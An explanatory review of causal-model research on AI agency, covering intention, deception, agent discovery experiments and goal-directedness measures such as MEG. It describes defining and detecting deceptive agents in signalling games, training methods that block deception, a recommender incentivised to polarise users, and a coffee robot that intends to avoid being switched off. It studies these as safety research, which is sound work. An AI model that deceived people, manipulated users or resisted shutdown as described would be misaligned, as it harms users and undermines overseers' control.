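Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided everyone else behaved as the causal model describes. This helps determine who was responsible for an outcome, which a causal game's utilities and equilibria don't directly show. But the structure is a tree with a branch for every combination of actions, so it is less compact than a diagram. Even the car example, with three agents and two options each, has 13 states.

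### Intention as a reason for acting

An incentive describes what an agent could gain, but people also want to know whether the agent did something on purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an intended outcome as one that gave the agent its reason for choosing an action over some alternative. If the alternative would have been at least as good for the agent had it also produced the outcome, the agent intended that outcome.

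For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will. Lawyers sometimes count such near-certain side effects as indirect intent, but this definition covers only direct intent.

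Some actions have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and wouldn't give for any one of these alone. The full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes Y to provide the reason together. It also allows a set of settings W, where a setting is one combination of values for the model's random inputs. If the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂, it intentionally causes every outcome in Y, in the settings W, when two conditions hold:

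- **The outcomes are reason enough.** E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y held in the settings W at the values it has under π].
- **Nothing in the sets is superfluous.** No smaller set of outcomes or settings meets the first condition.

The second condition excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter that Alice will also receive, and outcomes that happen by luck. For example, if a user falls asleep with a video app running, the app's recommender meets its viewing-time goal, but it would have done so whatever it had recommended. Under an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, the recommender could count as having intended this outcome, although it had no influence over it.

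Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, namely that a path must run from the decision through the outcome to a utility. But a particular model on a graph with such a path can have one without the other.

The recommender of political posts has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions, but it doesn't count as intending to polarise anyone. The test for the incentive kept the polarising post and changed users' opinions. The test for intention instead keeps the opinions that the polarising post produces and changes the post. With those opinions fixed, a neutral post would get 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 clicks, against 0.80 for the polarising post, so the recommender would still choose the polarising post.

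If polarised users also clicked on neutral posts at a rate of 0.9, the neutral post would get 0.84 clicks in this test. That is more than 0.80, so the recommender would count as intending to polarise users.

The first result is awkward because the recommender chooses the polarising post only for its effect on opinion. Ward and colleagues want their definition to include the necessary means to an intended end. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to avoid being switched off, because otherwise it can't deliver the coffee. The definition appears to miss means that are useful only in combination with the original action, such as polarised opinions that raise clicks only on polarising posts.

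### Inferring intention from behaviour

An agent's intentions also depend on what it believes. In an example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over. To apply the definition, a researcher therefore needs the agent's own causal model, which is hard to extract from an AI system.

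Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test instead, which doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. A researcher guarantees an outcome in the agent's environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome counts as intended, provided, as before, that nothing in the set is superfluous. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and chooses a policy over the alternative only when that policy is strictly better.

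They first applied the test to other researchers' earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it instead, the agent still went to the end of the level, so the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

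They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They compared its responses to a prompt with and without an added sentence that guaranteed some outcome.

- **Medical help.** A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make the user seek help.
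- **A word game.** Instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if they had mentioned an apple.
- **An instrumental goal.** Told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey". Once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana".

The paper prints individual exchanges as demonstrations and does not report how often each response occurred. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the added sentence caused the change. The word game is more convincing than the aspirin example because it includes a comparison. Mentioning an apple also changed the prompt, but GPT-4 kept pursuing the same goal.

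A fourth exchange shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once the prompt mentioned C-4. In the second case, the intention may have been real. The problem is that a sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change the model's beliefs or goals.

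### Deception as an intended false belief

Ward and others published a causal definition of deception in 2023, based on the idea that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision
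2. T believes the proposition, and it is false
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Their example is a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees S's choice and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

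In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because T would then attack. When S is weak, all three conditions for deception hold.

S's average utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. If T were guaranteed not to attack, S could honestly retreat when weak and get 3 every time. S therefore defends in order to stop T attacking, which meets the first condition. T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong, but it would attack if it saw that S was weak. By the behavioural definition, T falsely believes that S is strong.

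The third condition holds because S would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't express a belief that it is strong. This condition requires only that a system lack a belief, so it can also cover a system that makes claims without regard to whether they are true.

With a small change to the payoffs, S no longer deceives T under this definition. Suppose a weak S also gets the extra point for defending. It still defends, and T still wrongly concludes that S is strong. But a weak S would now defend even if T were guaranteed not to attack, because it would get 3 by defending and only 2 by retreating. Misleading T is therefore a side effect.

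*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on what the system would have done if the outcome were guaranteed, so the near miss could count as deception if it happened systematically. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signalling theory from animal research and emphasises false beliefs that benefit the system.

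Sahbane and colleagues used their definition to train agents not to deceive. One method was a path-specific objective, which removed S's influence on T's decision during training. The other was a **shield**, which starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only after checking that the new policy isn't deceptive. The check tests the conditions for deception in every possible setting.

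They compared these methods in the war game and in a reporting game. In the reporting game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to T, which then bets on the number. S usually gains if T bets correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more by misleading T. T does best by trusting every report, since most are true.

| Training method | War game | Reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
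| Path-specific objective | Honest, best honest reward | Honest, but learned nothing useful |
| Shield | Honest, best honest reward | Honest, best honest reward |

The path-specific objective failed in the reporting game because S can earn points only by influencing T. Removing that influence stops both honest and deceptive reports from earning S points, whereas the shield could distinguish between them.

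These games were an easy test for the shield, however, because each lasted one step, T's policy never changed, and there were few enough settings to check them all. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every setting could become impractical in realistic problems, where developers might have to test a random sample instead. A sample could miss deception that benefits the agent only in rare situations, as it does in both of these games. The method also needs a safe policy to start from and a causal model that specifies what T would have done with different information.

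## Testing by experiment whether a system is an agent (2022)

The incentive criteria and redesigns described so far all start from a diagram, and whoever draws it chooses which variables are decisions and utilities. If the diagram is wrong, the conclusions about safety can be wrong too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed experiments to find out whether a system contains an agent and which variables are its decisions and utilities.

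One of their examples casts doubt on a safety claim from 2021. Everitt, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues had argued that the recommender would have no incentive to control users' later opinions if it were scored on the clicks predicted by a model of their original opinions. The diagram for this design has no path from posts through the later opinion to the score. But whether the design is safe depends on how developers built the user model, which the diagram doesn't show.

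Developers commonly train such a model on past clicks, which users made after the posts had already affected their opinions. With the click rates used earlier, the model would predict 0.80 clicks for the polarising post and 0.57 for the neutral one, so the recommender would still choose the polarising post. Suppose media literacy lessons reduce the share of users whom the polarising post polarises from 80% to 10%. The post would get only 0.45 clicks, a retrained model would predict this, and the recommender would switch to the neutral post. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, even though no path in its diagram runs through the later opinion. Kenton and colleagues say that this can be interpreted as influencing users in a goal-directed way.

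If the developers had instead predicted clicks with opinions fixed at a baseline, as in a path-specific objective, the lessons would not have affected the recommender. The same diagram fits both systems. Kenton and colleagues conclude that designers can trust the graphical criteria only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. That condition fails when the rule for predicting clicks depends on how posts affect opinions.

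In 2019, Paul Christiano had raised a related problem, in which a plausible diagram of a two-part learning system did not show an obvious incentive.

### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

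This definition is close to Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons. If a firm sets a price because of the profit it expects, changing how price affects profit should change the price it sets. The definition also fits the usual view in economics that agents choose policies to maximise utility, but it doesn't require a researcher to know in advance who is choosing or what they want.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and others formally defined an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by stating its objective. Kenton and colleagues point out two problems. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so simple that stating an objective can't shorten the description. The definition also depends only on what the system actually does, so it could wrongly count the rock as an agent. A test for adaptation avoids both problems because it depends on what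 the system would do if circumstances changed.

### The mouse and the cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice, X is its position and U is its utility.

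The expected utilities are:

- **Right:** 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- **Left:** 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. If it is an agent, it should also respond when an experimenter changes the environment:

| Change | Value of right | Value of left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese is usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
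| Slipping is reversed (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changes at once | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Half of all trials give cheese, wherever the mouse lands | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |

In the last row, the link between position and cheese is cut. Reversing the slipping would then not change the mouse's utility, so the mouse would have no reason to adapt to it.

The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine that an experimenter puts the mouse in the same environment many times, so it can learn from earlier trials. A change to the mechanism, such as moving the cheese, then applies to every trial, and the experimenter measures the mouse's policy after it has finished learning. Moving the mouse by hand in a single later trial changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy.

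The change also has to be large enough to alter which action is best. If the experimenter reduced q only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right would still be worth more than going left (0.55 versus 0.45). A perfectly rational mouse would keep going right, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it couldn't adapt.

### From experiments to a diagram

The method needs a list of ordinary variables, each paired with a mechanism variable that represents the rule determining that variable's value. In the mouse example, the mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the iciness of the floor and the placement of the cheese. The analysis then has three steps. Algorithm 1 covers the first two, and Algorithm 2 covers the third.

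The first step is to find the arrows. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables and varies only the possible cause. If the possible effect ever changes, there is an arrow.

For example, when the experimenter fixes the iciness and varies the placement of the cheese, the mouse's decision rule changes, so an arrow runs from placement to rule. The rule also changes when the experimenter fixes the placement and varies the iciness, so another arrow runs from iciness to rule. No arrow runs directly from the mouse's choice to its utility, because once the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, the choice no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The procedure works even when mechanisms influence one another in a loop, as the worker's and firm's rules do in the job market, because the experimenter intervenes on every variable except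 the one being tested for a response.

**2. Find the terminal links.** A link between two mechanisms can show that a decision-maker cares about a variable for its own sake, or only because of what follows from it. To tell these apart, the experimenter cuts the effects of ordinary variables in a way that the mouse can learn about. A link from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is **terminal** if it passes two checks:

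- V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything downstream.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything downstream.

The link from cheese placement to decision rule passes both checks. The first check requires no cuts, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The link from iciness to decision rule fails the first check, because once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice.

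The third step is to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal link runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal link runs out of its mechanism. Everything else is a chance variable. The mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable because it matters only as a means to the cheese. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal links belong to the same agent. If the system has no terminal links, as in a simple chain of physical causes, the result is an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

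Algorithm 3 works in the other direction, taking a diagram with labelled decisions and utilities and using Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance to work out which mechanism links should exist. A designer can use it to check an existing diagram. If the diagram implies that a recommender's policy won't respond to a change in how posts affect opinions, but an experiment shows that it does, the diagram is wrong.

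Under zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper, a reader asked how much computation the method needs. Kenton hadn't considered this in detail, but thought the time would grow with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly how fast the number of pairs grows. However, the published procedure can also require trying every combination of values for the other variables before it rules out an arrow between two variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs, and the other eight variables have 256 combinations for each pair. The paper mentions faster methods that rely on further assumptions, and Kenton suggested merging variables when the method needs too much computation. He expected merging to preserve whether the system contains any agent, but not necessarily the number of agents or the labels on particular variables.

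### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with decisions that affect the agent's own utility, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Agents respond optimally to every change that the experimenter makes to the mechanisms, and to one another.
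3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way whatever.

The paper singles out the first assumption because it excludes some cases of interest. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a person and a robot share a utility. The method finds the right mechanism links but assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Another case is an agent whose choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the first's. The method misclassifies the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables, although that agent could gain by choosing a policy that changes how the second behaves.

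The second check in step 2 depends on the assumption about ties. When the mouse's choice has no effect on its position, left and right are equally good. If the mouse still switched sides whenever the experimenter moved the cheese, its response would seem unrelated to the effects of its choice. The method would then remove the terminal link and fail to label the mouse's choice as a decision.

The fourth assumption is hard to check independently, because an experimenter who doesn't yet know which variables are decisions can't know that nothing else adapts in this way. The assumption also nearly restates the definition. Someone who thinks a system could adapt to its consequences without making decisions will not accept the labels, even if all the experiments are correct.

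Kenton and colleagues describe the other assumptions as more benign than the first, but optimal responses and unlimited interventions look harder to achieve in real systems. To satisfy the fifth assumption for the recommender, researchers would have to be able to change how posts affect users' opinions in any way, even so that polarising posts turned everyone into a moderate. To satisfy the second, they would have to let the recommender learn about each change until its policy was optimal. A real system might learn slowly or settle on a second-best policy, and the experiment could then miss an arrow.

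Both are much easier in a simulation, where researchers can rewrite the environment and repeat training with little effort. According to the paper, discovering diagrams automatically will probably be most practical there. But a simulated user responds to posts the way its programmers decided, so the resulting diagram is only as accurate as the simulation.

The method can also find decisions under weaker conditions, but it may then label some variables as decisions when they aren't. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to intervene in a way that changes the agent's optimal policy and that the agent can respond to.

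### The choice of variables

Even with perfect experiments, the labels depend on which variables a researcher includes. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. Three researchers study this process:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
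| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. A researcher who left out the blueprint would see only that a different thermometer appeared, and would label the thermometer as the decision. Kenton and colleagues don't regard these results as contradictory, because somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer and used the blueprint to do it.

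This is a problem for a safety check if the missing variable is the one that matters. For example, if a model of the recommender included posts and opinions but left out clicks, the method could label opinion as the utility. The recommender would then seem to be optimising for polarisation itself, although it only optimises for clicks.

Carey doubted that the definition could identify agents in physical systems. In a comment on Kenton's post, he wrote that it works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that in practice researchers would need to know what counts as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a practical way to do it.

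Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but said that repetition provides a natural one. The paper's appendix gives the example of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. Its earlier choices and payouts affect its later choices. If a researcher leaves the earlier rounds out of the diagram, a link remains from the mechanism behind the payouts to the program's policy. The labelling step then marks the choice as a decision and the payout as its utility, as expected.

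Roman Leventov raised two further objections on LessWrong, where *Discovering Agents* was also posted. First, researchers often can't intervene on a mechanism and see it only through the variable it controls. He thought such a mechanism was a product of the modeller's imagination. Second, a reflective agent may change its whole policy after a single event, instead of waiting for many trials. For example, a person who slips once on the ice may immediately rethink their route. A change to an ordinary variable has then altered their decision rule, but the method treats changes to variables and changes to decision rules as separate.

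The paper refers to empirical data, but Everitt defended the work on different grounds. He wrote in the discussion that nobody could yet run an algorithm that listed every agent in an environment, and that for him the main value was that the experiments were possible in principle. They give researchers a definite question to ask about a diagram, even if they can answer it only by imagining the result. Kenton and colleagues reached the corrected account of the recommender this way, by working out how its policy would respond without training one.

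### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room instead, an existing thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather and make the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

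They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. If developers change the environment and train again, they will usually get a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The learned policy is generally not an agent, because it doesn't change after training. A mouse-like program that had learned to go right would keep going right after the experimenter moved the cheese. Similarly, the policy trained on CoinRun kept heading for the end of the level after researchers moved the coin.

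Kenton and colleagues consider this a useful result, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. Everitt applied the same reasoning to Carey's examples. If humans had evolved in a different world, their spinal reflexes would be different, so these reflexes reflect a "decision" by evolution. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves rather than just inheriting their agency. An ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because people adapt to new environments without having to evolve again.

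A system can be dangerous without being a proper agent. After training, the recommender may fail the adaptation test, but it will still show polarising posts. Developers who tested only the finished recommender could conclude that it had no goals and miss the reason for its behaviour. They would also need to examine the training process and ask whether it would have produced a different policy if posts had affected opinions differently.

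But the difference between a frozen policy and a proper agent affects what people can do about a harmful system. If a frozen policy depends on one way of influencing users, blocking that influence may be enough, whereas a system that adapts by itself might find another way without retraining.

### Language models that adapt within a conversation

Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed in use, but their behaviour can change in response to earlier messages. *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, cites this in placing them on the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, learning from others. The lower levels are adaptation by evolution, by experience and by planning. Language models learn from humans in training, and people can also teach them some things in the prompt.

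Researchers have built other systems that learn in this way. In in-context reinforcement learning, as *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, an agent chooses its action according to

π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, Cₜ)

where sₜ is the current state, Cₜ is a record of earlier states, actions and rewards, and θ is the network's weights. The weights never change, but the record grows at each step, and with it the agent's behaviour can change. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers hypothesise that such a network carries out a learning algorithm as it processes the record.

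The robot policy in *Zeva* (2026) is even closer to what the adaptation test requires. It stores what the robot saw and did and what changed as a result, and uses this record to guide its next attempt at the task. It therefore learns from evidence about how its own actions affect the world.

Whether a trained language model can be an agent under the 2022 definition depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the complete rule that turns any conversation into a reply, training has fixed that rule, and the model by itself is not an agent. But a researcher could instead treat each reply as a decision in a repeated game, and the earlier conversation as the learning process. The policy is then how the model chooses after it has had time to learn, which can change while the weights stay the same.

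The bandit algorithm is a reason to treat the conversation as a learning process. The algorithm's code doesn't change as it plays, but Kenton and colleagues count its choice as a decision because how it chooses depends on earlier results. A language model that learns from the results of its actions during a conversation has the same structure, so it would be an agent even when considered without its training process, at least in environments where it adapts in this way.

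A text version of the mouse's world could test this. The model would play many rounds in one conversation and learn after each round only where it had landed and whether it had found the cheese. The experimenter would run each version of the environment from the table above in a separate conversation, without describing it to the model. An agent should end up going left when the cheese is usually on the left or the slipping is reversed. When cheese no longer depends on position, changing the slipping should not affect its choice. If the model still changed sides, it would be reacting to the slipping itself rather than to its effect on the chance of finding cheese.

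The model should not be able to see the cheese before choosing. Otherwise it could follow the rule "go to the cheese" in every version, and its choices would change even though its policy stayed the same. The prompt also matters, because telling the model to avoid the cheese would probably reverse its choices. The experiment would therefore identify the model and its prompt together as an agent, and the utility might come mainly from the prompt.

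Several studies have tested how language models respond when rules change without warning, with mixed results. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and language models learned which response to each made-up word earned a reward, and then all the rules reversed. A participant who understood that the rules reversed together could work out from one wrong answer that the others had reversed too. The paper describes the behaviour of humans and language models as converging.

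*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which participants have to notice that the sorting rule has changed. All the models except DeepSeek found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did. But those models made more perseverative errors (continuing to follow a rule that no longer works) than other errors.

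*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a still weaker response in Centaur, a model intended to simulate human participants in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and the rewarded option changed after 50 trials. On average, Centaur shifted only slightly away from the old option, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. Because Centaur is meant to imitate people's choices, this result is weaker evidence about models trained to succeed at tasks.

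Reversing the rules tests only whether a model's behaviour responds to a change. To show that the model responds because of the consequences, an experimenter would also need to cut the link between actions and rewards and see whether the response disappears. A yes-or-no definition also fits these results poorly, because any reliable difference in a model's choices is enough for an arrow in step 1. A model that shifted from the old option in 5% of trials could therefore get the same label as one that switched completely. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and which changes it can adapt to.

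## Measuring how goal-directed a system is (2024 to 2025)

The 2022 adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer, and that answer can depend on how a researcher draws the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the mouse and the cheese. A researcher can draw the cheese's placement as a mechanism variable (a rule that an experimenter changes between sets of trials) or as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes before it moves. The two drawings represent essentially the same causal model, but the 2022 test finds an agent only in the first.

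MacDermott and colleagues replaced the test with a score called **maximum entropy goal-directedness** (MEG), which needs no mechanism variables. They started from Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The better a goal predicts what a system does, the higher the system scores for that goal. The researcher adds the hypothesised goal to the model, so the utility doesn't have to be a variable already in it.

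### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose the decision to study and a utility U that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

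The policies in step 2 are the least committed ones, because they assume nothing about the system except how well it does. They cover every level of competence, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score. For a single decision, they have the form

π_β(d | pa) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, pa])

where pa is what the system observes. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. If there are n options, the score is

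MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(D | pa) − ln(1/n)]

with the average taken over what the system really does. When there are several decisions, the terms for each are added together.

Suppose that a mouse chooses between two tunnels, and only the right-hand one leads to cheese. If the mouse goes right 90% of the time, the best predictor is a policy that also goes right 90% of the time. The score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37

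| How often the mouse goes right | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 (ln 2) |

The score measures evidence. If the mouse goes right in nine of ten trials, that record is about 40 times as likely under the 90% policy as under random choice.

Adding a third tunnel, also empty, shows why step 2 uses randomness. If the mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time, the matching policy splits the other 20% equally between the empty tunnels, and the mouse scores 0.46. Always choosing the same empty tunnel when it misses the cheese would make the mouse more predictable, but its score would stay the same because wanting cheese doesn't explain that habit.

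The score doesn't change if the researcher doubles the utility or adds a constant to it, which matters because utilities have no natural units. An older method for inferring goals from behaviour would make the mouse look more goal-directed if cheese were worth twice as many points. A system also scores 0 for any utility that it can't affect, so a chess program scores 0 for the goal of making its opponent resign immediately if none of its moves can cause that. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, which makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

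A mouse that never goes right also scores 0.69 for getting cheese, because its choices are just as unlikely to be accidental and a negative β predicts them perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random choice. Without this change, an assistant that reliably harmed its users would score as highly for helping them as one that reliably helped.

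### When the goal is unknown

A researcher may suspect that a recommender is influencing its users' opinions but not know in which direction. They then name the variables that the goal might concern and take the highest score that any utility function over them achieves. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it, together with β, until its predictions stop improving. This search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

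The variables also have to exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise, any policy that never randomises would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

The recommender from earlier sections shows everyone the polarising post, so it scores 0.69 for clicks. It also scores 0.69 for polarising users, and for anything else the choice of post affects, so identifying its goal takes more evidence than this behaviour alone.

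Now suppose that it knows each user's susceptibility and, to get the most clicks, shows the neutral post only to the 20% who never become polarised. Its score for clicks is still 0.69, but its score for polarising users falls to 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.49, so clicks now explain its behaviour better. The polarisation score falls because the choice of post makes no difference to whether those users become polarised, or to the 10% who become polarised whatever they see.

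A theorem in the paper helps researchers detect goals that lie far in the future. If a set of variables blocks every path between a decision and a later outcome, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. An agent pursuing something next week must therefore also appear goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow, so researchers don't have to wait a week to find evidence. However, the score can't show whether the agent cares about tomorrow's state for its own sake or only as a means to a later goal. The terminal links in the 2022 method were meant to make that distinction.

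### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

They first made a good policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. With a tenth of its moves random, the policy scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility the search found. With half random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with nine-tenths random, both were close to 0.

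They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares along each edge | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell because more policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The small rise in the last row doesn't fit this pattern. The other score stayed high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its path better. In the first row, the search's best score was 34.3 although the actual reward scores 37.8, so the search can miss good explanations.

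The policy that made a tenth of its moves at random scored far lower than the optimal policy for the same reward function, probably because random moves near the cliff lose a lot of reward. The calculation matches each policy to the most random policy that earns the same reward, and a policy that often falls off the cliff is matched to one that is nearly random.

To compute MEG, researchers must run other policies in the same environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. The score also applies only to the situations the system encountered. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the score with interventions like those in the 2022 method, to see whether a goal still predicts the system's behaviour after the environment changes.

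### Language models that don't use all their abilities

MEG can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of motivation. A mouse that often mixed up left and right would score low however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore asked how far a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

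GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Stacking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, the model could reach 17 cm if it used its abilities fully, and it reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

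They gave the models four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains random error.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
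- **Plan and execute:** build those two towers, although a fifth of the model's actions are replaced by random ones and a fifth of the replies contain a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

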